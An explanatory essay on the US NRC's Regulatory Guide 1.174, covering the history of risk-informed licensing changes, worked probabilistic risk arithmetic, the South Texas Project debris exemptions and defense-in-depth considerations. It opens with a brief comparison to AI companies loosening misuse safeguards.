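# Regulatory Guide 1.174: five principles for changing a nuclear plant's licensing basis, and whether they could govern AI safeguards

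## What the guide is and why the NRC wrote it

Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how the owner of a nuclear power plant can use risk analysis to justify a change to the requirements on that plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, first issued the guide in 1998 and published its third revision in January 2018. An owner who follows it has to show that the change complies with the regulations, keeps successive layers of protection in place, leaves enough safety margin and raises the risk of an accident only slightly, if at all. The owner also has to monitor the plant afterwards.

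The requests are usually mundane. A company may want to test certain valves less often, inspect fewer lengths of pipe, or keep the reactor running for longer while a piece of safety equipment is under repair. Such requests raise the question of when an operator may give up some protection in return for lower cost or easier operation. Companies that build AI models face a similar question when they consider loosening a safeguard against misuse.

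### The licensing basis and the license amendment

A nuclear plant's licensing basis is the large body of requirements and promises that bind that particular plant. Revision 3 of the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) includes in it the regulations, the final safety analysis report, the technical specifications, the license conditions and the commitments made by the licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating license. In the safety analysis report, the licensee describes the plant and how it would respond to accidents. The technical specifications set operating limits. They might limit how many days a reactor may stay at power with a backup generator out of service, or set the interval between tests of a pump.

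Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) lets a licensee alter the facility described in the safety analysis report without prior NRC approval if the change stays within preset criteria. The guide does not cover changes that licensees approve themselves, although the NRC has proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let licensees use numerical risk results in approving such changes. The agency released the proposal on July 1, 2026, according to *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026).

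Other changes need the NRC's approval, usually through a license amendment. Under 10 CFR 50.90, the licensee files an application that fully describes the change. Section 50.91 provides for public comment and consultation with the state, and under 50.92 the NRC weighs the amendment by the considerations that govern initial licenses, so far as they apply. If the change would violate a regulation, the licensee must also request an exemption under 10 CFR 50.12, which excuses that plant from the rule.

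### Fixed requirements and probabilistic risk assessment

The NRC has traditionally set requirements using what it calls the deterministic approach. The designer assumes a specified accident, such as a break in a large coolant pipe, and shows by cautious calculation that the plant can cope with it, often assuming that one component in the responding system also fails. The test is pass/fail and doesn't require an estimate of how often such pipes break, which is an advantage when the frequency is unknown. But it doesn't measure how much a requirement improves safety, and it helps little with accidents outside the specified set, such as those in which several things fail at once.

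In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the chains of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how often each would occur. A chain starts with an initiating event, which is a disturbance such as a pipe break or a loss of electrical power, and continues through the failures of the equipment and people that should have dealt with it. To estimate a chain's frequency, the analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure that follows.

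Take a plant that loses its connection to the electrical grid. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel goes on giving off heat, and the pumps that cool it need electricity, which two emergency diesel generators should supply. The following numbers are round figures for illustration only and describe no real plant:

- The plant loses grid power 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years.
- When that happens, the probability that both diesel generators fail is 0.002.
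- When both have failed, the probability that the crew does not restore power before the core overheats is 0.05.

The frequency of the whole sequence is 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.000004, or 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. That is one such accident in 250,000 years of running one reactor.

Each probability is conditional on what has already gone wrong. The second would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 if each generator failed once in 50 attempts, independently of the other. The example uses a figure five times higher because two similar machines can fail from one shared cause, such as contaminated fuel or the same mistake by the same maintenance crew. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and an analyst who left it out would get a core damage estimate five times too low.

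The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum over all the sequences in the model. If fᵢ is the frequency of the initiating event in sequence i, and pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on are the failure probabilities that follow it, then

CDF = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

A full PRA covers breakdowns inside the plant, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, whether the reactor is at full power, at low power or shut down, though many PRAs cover less.

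Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant if the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, holds. The guide therefore has a second measure, the large early release frequency (LERF). The NRC defines it as the total frequency of accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly from the containment, before evacuation or other offsite protective action takes effect, and could cause early health effects. If one in ten of the blackout accidents above ended that way, the sequence would add 4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the plant's LERF.

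Suppose the licensee asks to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer repairs, and this raises the probability that neither generator is available from 0.002 to 0.0022. The sequence frequency rises from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. The increase, 4 × 10⁻⁷, is the change in core damage frequency, or ΔCDF. ΔLERF is the corresponding change in the frequency of large early releases. A deterministic analysis could establish whether one generator alone can carry the load, but not how much the extra days of repair add to the risk. The PRA can estimate that increase, but the estimate is only as good as the 0.002 and 0.05 used to calculate it.

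### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 1995 policy statement

The NRC distrusted these numbers for some years before it built a policy on them. In 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The study, led by Norman Rasmussen, analyzed accident sequences of this kind for large reactors and estimated the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers from the American Physical Society objected, among other things, that its fatality estimates left out deaths more than 24 hours after an accident. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary.

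Two months later, a small loss of coolant at Three Mile Island turned into a partial meltdown after the operators responded badly. Rasmussen's group had rated small breaks as more likely than large ones and had insisted on counting human error. The accident supported a method that includes small breaks and operator mistakes, though one accident could not confirm the 1-in-20,000 figure. The NRC came to accept the method, and in the 1990s all US plants submitted risk assessments to the agency.

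In August 1986 the Commission issued a policy statement on safety goals, which gave regulators a benchmark for estimates of risk. It set the acceptable risk from a nuclear plant at 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces. Those goals concern deaths, and calculating deaths takes a further stage of analysis with its own uncertainties. So for plant-level decisions the NRC uses core damage frequency (CDF) as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancer and large early release frequency (LERF) as a stand-in for the risk of early death.

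The guide follows directly from a policy statement on PRA that the Commission adopted in August 1995. The statement has four parts. The NRC would use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic approach and support defense in depth. It would use PRA to cut unnecessary conservatism in existing requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones. Assessments should be as realistic as practicable, with supporting data open to public review. The agency would also account for uncertainty when using the safety goals to judge whether existing plants needed new requirements. The Commission mainly expected better safety decisions, but also more efficient use of NRC staff and less unnecessary burden on licensees.

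Under the statement, risk analysis can support adding requirements as well as removing them. It also specifies that licensees must comply with existing rules until the NRC revises them, even if a risk estimate is favorable.

### The 1998 guide and its three revisions

The NRC published drafts in June 1997, held a workshop that August and received about 40 sets of written comments. *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice that announced the final guide, describes the comments and the NRC's replies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which spoke for the industry, called the drafts a milestone but worried about the cost of preparing applications compared with the benefit, the use of numerical guidelines, the treatment of uncertainty, and the standard a licensee's PRA would have to meet.

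The agency made several concessions. It created a category of very small risk increases for which a licensee would not generally need a detailed estimate of the plant's total risk. It cut the list of documents an application must include. It also dropped its reference to a draft technical standard for PRAs that commenters thought excessive for simple requests. That left no formal standard, so the staff had to judge each PRA by the agency's own review plan until one existed. The NRC replied that only experience would fully answer the question of cost.

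The first version, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (July 1998), already contained the five principles in nearly their present wording. The revisions have mostly changed the material around them.

Revision 1, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, November 2002), added a warning to licensees who would rather not submit any risk analysis. If new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, or a much greater potential for a known one, the NRC may request a risk analysis and has statutory authority to require action beyond the existing regulations.

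Revision 2, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011), narrowed the first principle. Until then, a licensee could propose a change that conflicted with a regulation if it tied the change to either an exemption or a petition to amend the rule. The 2011 text mentions only the exemption. The revision also closed the gap in the 1998 version by referring licensees to Regulatory Guide 1.200 for deciding whether a PRA is technically adequate, and to NUREG-1855, a report on the treatment of uncertainty.

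The main change in the 2018 revision is a longer and more precise discussion of defense in depth. The Commission had ordered this so that staff and licensees would apply the idea consistently. The NRC's Federal Register notice announcing the revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), lists the other changes. The NRC replaced the terms "PRA quality" and "technical adequacy" with "PRA acceptability", expanded the guidance on uncertainty and on adding up risks from different hazards, updated the charts of acceptable risk increases, and explained how the guide applies to new reactors.

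### Five principles and four steps

In the 2018 text the principles are as follows:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the licensee explicitly ties it to a request for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth, the practice of providing successive layers of protection so that safety does not rest on any one of them.
3. The change maintains sufficient safety margins, a safety margin being the distance between the load that engineers expect a component or barrier to bear and the load at which it fails.
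4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the Commission's safety goals.
5. The licensee monitors the effect of the change by measuring performance.

The NRC expects a change to meet all five principles. Only the fourth depends on a PRA for its main evidence, and a change with a very low ΔCDF must still meet the other four.

An application has four steps, which the NRC calls elements. The licensee can repeat them as needed. In the request for longer generator repairs, for example, the licensee could return to the first step after an awkward result in the second.

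The licensee first defines the change, identifying the technical specification at issue and every system and procedure that the new limit would affect. It considers why the requirement exists and collects the relevant engineering studies, operating data and PRA results. At this stage, the NRC expects the licensee to look for places where the plant needs stricter requirements as well as places where looser ones would be enough.

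The second step is the engineering analysis, which covers defense in depth, safety margins and the change in risk. The analysis must describe the plant as it is actually built and run. Its depth depends on the request, and a qualitative argument may be enough for a change that clearly lowers risk.

Third, the licensee plans how to introduce the change and what to measure afterwards. In this example, it might measure how often the generators start and run when called on, because the case for the longer repair time depends on an assumption about that rate. If the analysis is uncertain or the change affects equipment throughout the plant, the NRC expects the licensee to introduce it gradually.

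Last, the licensee submits the request with the methods, main assumptions and results. If the change increases risk, the application should also describe the benefits, which should be in proportion to the increase. The licensee may cite benefits such as savings of money and staff time, or lower radiation doses to workers.

### What "voluntary" means

A regulatory guide describes a method that the NRC staff will accept. It is not a regulation, so a licensee may use a different method if that method supports the findings that the law requires. This guide covers light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. In 2018 the NRC stated that it did not intend to impose the guide on holders of existing licenses. The staff may not treat departure from the guide as a violation unless the guide has become part of the plant's licensing basis, and a licensee who thinks the staff are imposing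 it improperly can appeal.

A licensee can also submit a request without risk information. Traditional engineering analysis is normally sufficient for a change that fits positions the staff have already approved. If a change goes beyond those positions, the staff may ask for risk information. If the licensee declines to provide it, the staff review the request by traditional methods and decide whether it is justified.

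A licensee has less freedom when it requests an amendment on a matter central to the guide, because the staff may ask it to either follow the guide or offer an equivalent process. The licensee must also show that its "risk assessment approach, methods, and data are appropriate for the decision to be made", in the NRC's words. The staff then reach their own judgment on the whole application. The licensee can choose a different process, but doing so does not lower the standard of proof, and silence or missing data count against the request.

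### The more permissive policy that the NRC rejected

The law requires the NRC to reasonably assure adequate protection of public health and safety, whatever the cost. Many requirements go beyond that level. Every version of the guide since 1998 has described a policy for these extra requirements that the NRC could have adopted but did not. Under this policy, which the NRC calls "a more generous regulatory framework", a licensee could drop any measure that adequate protection did not need, provided that the measure did little to reduce overall risk or that its continuing cost exceeded its safety benefit.

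That policy would keep the legal minimum intact and stop licensees from spending money on precautions that achieve almost nothing. It also seems to fit the 1995 aim of cutting unnecessary conservatism better than the policy the NRC chose. The NRC permits only small increases in risk, and only if sufficient defense in depth and safety margins remain, so a measure can stay in force even when its costs are out of proportion to its benefits.

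The NRC gives two reasons for the restriction. The first is that risk estimates are uncertain. If a licensee removed everything above the minimum and its risk estimate was too low, the plant would fall below the minimum. The second is that safety issues "related to design, construction, and operational matters" continue to emerge even though the industry is mature. Better data on the generators in the earlier example would reduce the first problem but not the second, because a risk estimate can't include hazards that nobody has noticed.

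The agency concludes from this that reactors should routinely operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection". In 2018 it added that the margin is meant to provide reasonable assurance that the plant will continue to meet the minimum. It does not calculate how wide the margin should be, but offers the numerical objectives derived from its safety goals as an example of such a margin. How much margin is justified depends largely on how much risk one thinks is missing from the models. A PRA cannot determine that, because it contains only the risks somebody thought to include.

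## Compliance with regulations and sufficient safety margins

The first principle concerns compliance with regulations and the third concerns safety margins. Neither contains a risk number.

### Compliance and exemptions

If a change would break a regulation, NRC reviewers must check that the application requests an exemption under 10 CFR 50.12, according to their manual, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2002).

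The NRC can grant an exemption only if the law authorizes it, it poses no undue risk to public health or safety, and it is consistent with the common defense and security. Special circumstances must also exist, such as when applying the rule to a particular plant would not serve the rule's underlying purpose or is not necessary to achieve it (10 CFR 50.12(a)(2)(ii)).

A low risk estimate helps with only some of these findings. Suppose a licensee calculates that breaking a rule would raise its CDF by 10⁻⁹ per reactor-year. That figure supports a claim of no undue risk, but it is irrelevant to whether the law authorizes an exemption. A licensee that goes ahead before the NRC grants an exemption is violating the rule. In the 2002 manual, the NRC writes that risk analysis "will inform, but it will not determine regulatory decisions".

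The NRC allows only small increases in risk partly because risk estimates are uncertain. That uncertainty is also a reason to keep compliance as a separate requirement. If a licensee could drop a rule whenever its own PRA showed little benefit, an error in the PRA could remove the protection that would have limited the damage from that error. The drawback is that a licensee may have to spend a lot of money to comply with a rule that does little for safety at its plant. The operator of the South Texas Project argued that it was in this position.

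### Debris at the South Texas Project

The South Texas Project has two pressurized water reactors. If a large coolant pipe broke in one of them, the escaping jet would tear insulation off nearby pipes. Emergency pumps would later draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment and send it back through the core. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps, but enough insulation fiber can clog the strainers, and finer fiber that gets through can lodge in the core and hinder cooling. The NRC made this a formal safety issue in 1996, and in 2004 it asked the owners of all pressurized water reactors to check their plants for the problem and make any changes needed.

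*Generic Safety Issue 191* (Billings, Kaspar and Kee, 2018), a conference paper partly written by the licensee's own staff, reports that the licensee replaced its 56-square-foot strainers with 1,880-square-foot ones. It tested them on the assumption that a break would strip insulation up to seven break diameters away. The accepted distance later became 17 diameters. This multiplies the volume of a spherical zone by (17/7)³, or about 14, so the test no longer covered the worst breaks.

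The licensee could have complied by removing insulation. Billings and colleagues estimate that avoiding this work saved about $43 million and spared workers 176 rem of radiation exposure. They argue that the safety benefit of removal did not justify the expense or the radiation exposure.

Instead, the licensee asked for exemptions from four requirements, which the agency describes in the NRC's *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017), the notice that granted them:

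- 10 CFR 50.46(a)(1)(i) requires the licensee to calculate how well emergency cooling would work for pipe breaks of different sizes, locations and "other properties", including the most severe. The NRC counts debris among the other properties.
- General Design Criterion 35 requires the emergency system to cool the core after a pipe break even if the worst single failure also occurs.
- General Design Criterion 38 requires systems that remove heat from the containment and quickly bring down its pressure and temperature.
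- General Design Criterion 41 requires systems that clean the containment atmosphere of radioactive material and control hydrogen.

The design criteria do not rule out a risk-based demonstration. But the NRC had always read all four requirements as calling for a deterministic one, so it treated an exemption as the proper way to allow anything else.

The licensee's 2013 application relied on a model meant to simulate the whole problem, from the pipe break to the clogged strainer. The model could vary up to 50 parameters over many thousands of accident sequences. It compared the actual plant with a hypothetical one that had no debris-producing insulation. The NRC staff concluded that the application did not adequately discuss or justify the exemptions, as the South Texas Project acknowledged in its written response.

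The larger difficulty was uncertainty about the resistance of a clogged strainer, which depends on the type and amount of debris, when it arrives and how fast the water flows. The licensee would have needed years of tests to determine it. Lisa Regner, the NRC's project manager, said the model had too many uncertainties for the staff, according to the transcript of the *643rd Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2017). By then the staff had held more than 40 public meetings and asked over 400 questions.

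The licensee switched to a simpler method called Risk over Deterministic. The licensee's strainers had passed a test with 191.78 pounds of fine fiber. It used the usual deterministic method for breaks that would produce less fiber than that, and assumed that any break producing more would lead to core damage. It also assumed that cooling would fail after any break wider than 16 inches in the hot legs, the pipes that carry heated water out of the reactor vessel.

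At 575 of about 628 possible break locations, no break of any size or direction would produce more fiber than the amount tested. At each of the other 53, the analysts found the smallest break that would exceed that amount and counted all larger breaks there as core damage, although some would produce less fiber because of their direction.

Billings and colleagues report that the licensee added up the frequencies of these breaks and obtained a ΔCDF of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and a ΔLERF of 3.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Both are in the range the NRC calls very small. At these rates, debris would cause one core-damage accident in about 6.7 million years of running one reactor, and one in 400 of those accidents would lead to a large early release.

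By assuming failure, the licensee avoided most of the argument about how clogged strainers behave. It still needed to know how often large pipes break, which strongly affects the result and on which there was no consensus. It took the break frequencies from a survey of expert judgment, and ran its calculation for the full range of published estimates and for each published way of combining the experts' answers.

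The NRC granted the exemptions on July 11, 2017. According to the notice, the staff's safety evaluation concluded that the risk from debris was very small and that the proposal met all five principles. The four requirements are meant to protect the public after a pipe break by ensuring adequate cooling and cleanup. The agency concluded from the staff's findings that a deterministic demonstration was not necessary to achieve that purpose, and this was the special circumstance. It also found that the exemptions posed no undue risk, did not affect security and fell within its powers under the Atomic Energy Act.

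This reasoning made the special-circumstances test fairly easy to pass. If the purpose of a rule is to protect the public in an accident, a convincing estimate of very low risk is most of the evidence needed to show that strict compliance is unnecessary. The same estimate supported the finding of no undue risk. The first principle is also somewhat circular, because the NRC counted the exemption request as satisfying it and then cited the five principles as grounds for granting the exemption.

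The requirement still had practical effects. The licensee had to name the rules and list the welds for which it wanted relief, and the staff could find its first justification inadequate. The NRC prepared an environmental assessment and published its reasons. The exemptions cover only large hot-leg breaks and breaks that exceed the fiber limit, so the deterministic requirement still applies to all others.

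Most plants did not need this kind of relief. Regner told the committee that all 18 plants that had chosen to resolve the issue with existing deterministic models had done so by May 2017. PG&E had planned to use risk information but returned to a deterministic approach after further strainer tests and did not need a license amendment. The NRC also wrote guidance for a risk-informed treatment of debris under 10 CFR 50.46c(e), which would let a licensee use a risk calculation to comply with the regulation instead of asking for an exemption.

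### The two-part test for safety margins

For the third principle, the NRC accepts a two-part test, though a licensee may propose an equivalent one:

1. The change meets the codes and standards that apply, or alternatives that the NRC has approved.
2. The change meets the acceptance criteria in the plant's safety analyses, or the licensee proposes revised criteria that leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

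The codes include the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which has rules for inspecting reactor piping. An acceptance criterion is a limit that a calculated result must not cross. For example, 10 CFR 50.46(b) sets a limit of 2,200°F on the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

During the debris project, the South Texas team simulated a core in which debris blocked every fuel assembly except one. Billings and colleagues report that the cladding stayed below 800°F, more than 1,400 degrees under the limit. Regulators set such limits below the point at which they expect serious damage. A licensee may be able to use some of the gap between the calculated value and the limit, but it would have to get the limit changed to use any of the gap between the limit and serious damage.

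### The same average margin with different failure probabilities

How likely a component is to fail depends on how much its load and capacity vary, as well as on the average margin between them. In the invented example below, components A and B have the same average load and the same average capacity, in arbitrary units, but B's load and capacity vary twice as much, as measured by their standard deviations.

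| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 100 | 100 |
| Average capacity | 140 | 140 |
| Average margin | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of load | 6 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of capacity | 8 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 10 | 20 |
| Probability that load exceeds capacity | 0.00003 | 0.023 |

Each component fails when its load exceeds its capacity. If load and capacity are independent and follow normal distributions, the probability of failure is

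P = Φ(−(μ_C − μ_L) / √(σ_C² + σ_L²))

where μ_C and μ_L are the average capacity and load, σ_C and σ_L are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For component A, the average margin is 40/10 = 4 standard deviations, and the component fails about once in 32,000 demands. For component B, it is 40/20 = 2 standard deviations, and the component fails about once in 44. To make B as reliable as A without reducing its variability, an engineer would have to raise its average capacity from 140 to 180.

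An engineer can detect the difference with a deterministic analysis, without calculating a probability. The analysis compares a high load with a low capacity, for instance by raising the load and lowering the capacity by two standard deviations each. A then has a load of 112 and a capacity of 124, so it passes, while B has a load of 124 and a capacity of 108, so it fails.

The probabilities are less reliable than the table suggests. They depend on the far ends of the two distributions, where there are usually few data. They are also calculated as if load and capacity vary independently, which may be false if, for example, heat both increases the load and weakens the metal. With a correlation of −0.5 between load and capacity, the failure probability of component A rises to about 0.0005, or 16 times the figure in the table.

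South Texas had to make a similar high-and-low comparison for its emergency pumps. A pump that draws hot water needs enough pressure at its inlet to keep the water from boiling, and a clogged strainer reduces that pressure. For plants that must rely on containment pressure, the NRC's guidance is to underestimate that pressure and overestimate the water temperature. One simulation could not easily do both, because the assumptions that lowered the pressure also cooled the water. The licensee therefore took the pressure from a calculation with all equipment running and the temperature from a more conservative design calculation.

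### How much margin is sufficient

The 2018 guide has about nine pages on defense in depth and two short paragraphs on safety margins. The guide doesn't set a minimum margin or specify how much of the uncertainty a margin has to cover. Its definition is also partly circular when a licensee proposes a new acceptance criterion, because margins are sufficient if the new criterion provides "sufficient margin to account for uncertainty".

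A change could also use up most of the available margin and still comply with the regulations. If it raised the calculated peak cladding temperature in some accident from 800°F to 2,100°F, the result would still meet the 2,200°F limit. A PRA that counted every temperature below the limit as a success would show no increase in core damage frequency, so the change might satisfy the fourth principle too.

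The best reply is that the codes and the plant's own analyses supply the missing content. No single figure could suit both a pipe weld and a diesel generator, and people who write a code for pipe welds know more about them than people who write a general guide. In its 2002 manual, the NRC tells reviewers to examine the engineering analyses and data that identify a plant's margins, along with the design features and activities that preserve them.

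That reply is convincing when a change stays within an established code, but weaker when the accepted calculation changes. The South Texas strainers had passed their test, and the plant lost much of its apparent margin when the assumed reach of the jet went from 7 diameters to 17, though the equipment was the same. In the exemption notice, the NRC concludes that the proposal maintains sufficient margins but does not give a figure. Some of the margin came from the test, which included a type of insulation that clogs strainers badly and that the licensee later removed. Billings and colleagues do not estimate how much difference this made.

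The requirement did affect the outcome, however. Billings and colleagues write that the team gave up its first method partly because it did not understand the uncertainties well enough to assure defense in depth and safety margin. So the staff can use a loosely defined standard to reject a weak case. But a licensee may not find out what counts as sufficient until the review is well under way.

### Margin and defense in depth

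Safety margin and defense in depth both protect against mistakes in the analysis. Margin is the spare capacity of one component or barrier, and defense in depth is the protection that remains if that component or barrier fails. The larger strainers at South Texas gave the plant more margin against clogging. The containment is a separate layer that would hold back radioactive material if the strainers clogged anyway and the core melted.

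If an engineer adds a second component B as a backup and the two components fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.0005. As with the diesel generators, a common cause, such as an unusually high load on both components, would raise that probability. More capacity would help with high load, but a backup that works on a different principle would help more with a design flaw.

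A loss of margin in one component can also weaken several layers of defense. At South Texas, the strainers supply water to the pumps that cool the core and the sprays that cool the containment. If they clogged, the plant could lose core cooling and part of the containment's protection at once. The two-part margin test does not directly address this dependence, which the NRC covers separately in seven considerations for defense in depth.

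## Consistency with defense in depth

Under the second principle, a change must be consistent with defense in depth, the use of successive layers of protection. The NRC values these layers partly because they may also work against failures that nobody has foreseen.

A licensee may change how a plant achieves defense in depth if it understands the effects and can show that enough protection remains. The licensee compares the plant after the change with the existing licensing basis. The guide presumes that the existing plant has adequate defense in depth unless there is a known violation or new information shows that the licensing basis is deficient.

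### The four layers

The guide divides a plant's defenses into four layers:

1. A robust design survives hazards and keeps disturbances rare.
2. If a disturbance occurs anyway, other equipment and the operators prevent core damage.
3. If the core is damaged, the containment holds the radioactive material.
4. If material escapes, the plant's location in a thinly populated area and the ability to shelter or evacuate people protect the public.

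In the defense against a loss of grid power, a dependable grid connection belongs to the first layer and the diesel generators to the second. The containment and the evacuation plan matter only if the generators fail and the crew can't restore power in time.

### The seven considerations

The guide lists seven considerations for judging whether a change weakens these layers. A licensee should address all seven, even if only to explain briefly why the change does not affect one of them. The examples below are hypothetical unless they name a plant.

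1. The change preserves a reasonable balance among the layers. They need not be equally strong, but the change must not significantly weaken any of them. A licensee could not abandon its system for warning nearby residents on the grounds that its reactor is unlikely to have an accident.

2. The plant keeps capable equipment and does not rely too heavily on programs such as inspection, training and housekeeping. Suppose a licensee removes a fire barrier between two sets of cables and instead forbids workers to leave flammable material in the room. The cables' safety now depends on everyone obeying the rule. The NRC accepts some compensatory measures of this kind, especially for rare or temporary conditions, but may consider the reliance excessive when a program replaces an engineered safety function.

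3. Systems keep their redundancy, independence and diversity, in proportion to how often the plant needs them and how serious their failure would be. Two diesel generators are redundant if either can carry the load, and independent if they do not share a fuel tank or other support. A cooling pump driven by steam adds diversity because it works on a different principle. If the licensee connected both generators to one fuel tank, a leak in the tank could disable both.

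4. The plant keeps adequate defenses against common-cause failure. If a licensee currently uses separate crews to service its two generators, a proposal to use one would weaken an existing defense.

5. The plant keeps multiple barriers to radioactive material. These are the fuel cladding, the pressure boundary of the coolant system and the containment, along with the equipment that protects them. In a pressurized water reactor, thin tubes in the steam generators separate radioactive coolant from the water that drives the turbine. A ruptured tube breaches the coolant boundary and can give radioactive material a path around the containment. A licensee that wanted to inspect the tubes less often would have to show that ruptures would not become significantly more frequent.

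6. The plant keeps sufficient defenses against human error, including mistakes by maintenance workers. Raising a reactor's power increases the heat that the fuel gives off after shutdown, which may leave operators less time to start a backup pump by hand. The licensee would need to show that they could still do it reliably.

7. The plant continues to meet the intent of its design criteria. South Texas, for example, obtained an exemption from the usual way of showing that it met General Design Criterion 35, on emergency core cooling, but an exemption does not remove the need to consider what the criterion is for.

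The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to delete the last consideration, arguing that nobody had defined the intent of each criterion and that the regulations already covered the criteria. The NRC refused, according to its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the draft of the 2018 revision. Under the guide, however, complying with the regulations may fully address this consideration, so it adds most when a licensee asks for an exemption from them.

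### Combining the considerations

The guide tells licensees to assess the seven considerations together. A change passes if it has no significant impact on any single consideration "or there is not a significant impact collectively across all seven considerations". The exchange that produced this wording suggests that a change must meet both conditions, although the "or" literally requires only one. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked whether several small impacts could add up to a significant one, and the NRC replied that they could and that such a change might then fail. The guide does not define "significant" for either condition.

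A probabilistic risk assessment can help assess the balance among layers, since core damage frequency reflects prevention and large early release frequency also reflects containment. But the NRC states that risk results should not be the only basis for judging the balance reasonable. The licensee must also examine each layer using traditional engineering.

In a hypothetical example, a plant has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and one in ten core-damage accidents leads to a large early release, so its LERF is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The licensee adds a pump that halves the CDF but also removes some equipment that protects the containment, so one in five core-damage accidents now leads to a large early release. The LERF is still 10⁻⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

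By these two measures the plant is better off, because core damage is half as likely and a large release is no more likely than before. But the containment is now twice as likely to fail if the core is damaged. If an accident that the PRA left out damaged the core, the new pump might not help, and the weaker containment would make a release more likely.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a plant has two backups that each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

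Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability of a shared failure is 0.001, and each backup also has a 0.009 probability of failing on its own. If q is the failure probability of one backup and β is the fraction of its failures that are shared, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + (1 − β)²q² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

Both backups now fail together about once in 900 attempts, 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. More than 90% of these double failures come from the shared cause, although it causes only 10% of each machine's failures.

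A third identical backup would help little if the shared cause disables all three machines, because the probability of losing everything would fall only from about one in 900 to one in 1,000. With independent failures, it would fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Keeping two backups and halving the fraction of failures that are shared would reduce the probability from about one in 900 to about one in 1,700.

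A licensee can defend against the cause itself, for instance by testing each delivery of fuel for contamination. It can also break the link that lets one cause reach both machines, which engineers call a coupling factor, for example by using different maintenance crews. The guide tells the licensee to check whether the change does any of the following:

- introduces a new cause of shared failure without a defense against it;
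- makes an existing cause more likely;
- introduces a new coupling factor without a defense against it;
- weakens a defense that already exists.

PRAs include some common-cause failures, but the guide still requires a qualitative check. In the example, the result depends almost entirely on β, and there are fewer data for estimating β because double failures are much rarer than single ones.

Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors, suggested letting licensees compensate for a weaker common-cause defense by reducing the plant's total risk in some other way. The NRC disagreed, because lower total risk does not defend against common-cause failure. For example, halving the frequency of grid power losses would halve the frequency of blackouts in which both generators fail, but the generators would be just as likely to fail together once the grid was down.

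Southern Nuclear also complained that some NRC technical branches were blocking longer repair times because they disagreed about how much redundancy a plant needs during a repair. The company wanted the guide to say that a licensee does not have to show that the plant could withstand a single failure during a brief outage, as long as the change meets the risk criteria. The NRC declined to add such a specific rule. The guide allows temporary losses of redundancy, but it does not prevent this disagreement from recurring.

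### Pumps that depend on the containment

The hardest test of this principle has been a dispute over the pumps that cool the core after a pipe break. As at South Texas, low pressure at a pump's inlet can cause cavitation, in which the hot water boils and forms bubbles. Too much cavitation can make the pump fail.

A pipe break also fills the containment with steam and heats the air or nitrogen inside, so the pressure rises. Some licensees count this extra pressure when they calculate whether their pumps will work, a practice known as taking credit for containment accident pressure. But then a large enough leak in the containment could stop the pumps and lead to core damage, and the same leak would let radioactive material escape.

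Some early reactor designs took this credit. In November 1970 the agency issued guidance against it on the recommendation of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of technical experts. The agency did not apply the guidance to plants that already had the credit, and it later allowed other plants to take the credit. In 2003 it repeated its objection but made an exception for operating plants where the necessary modifications would be impracticable.

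By January 2011, 60 of 69 pressurized water reactors and 19 of 35 boiling water reactors did not meet the 1970 position. Borchardt (2011), the NRC's executive director for operations, reported these figures in *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System*, which set out the staff's case to the Commission, the agency's governing body. The dispute had become urgent because owners wanted to raise the power of their reactors. Higher power means more heat after shutdown and hotter water at the pumps, which makes cavitation more likely. Two applications were on hold.

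The advisory committee argued that the credit seriously compromised the independence of accident prevention and mitigation. It wanted each licensee to show that it could not practicably eliminate the need for the credit with new or requalified equipment. The licensee would then have to use a plant-specific risk assessment to show that the increase in risk was small. The assessment would have to include fires, earthquakes and operator errors that could affect the pressure.

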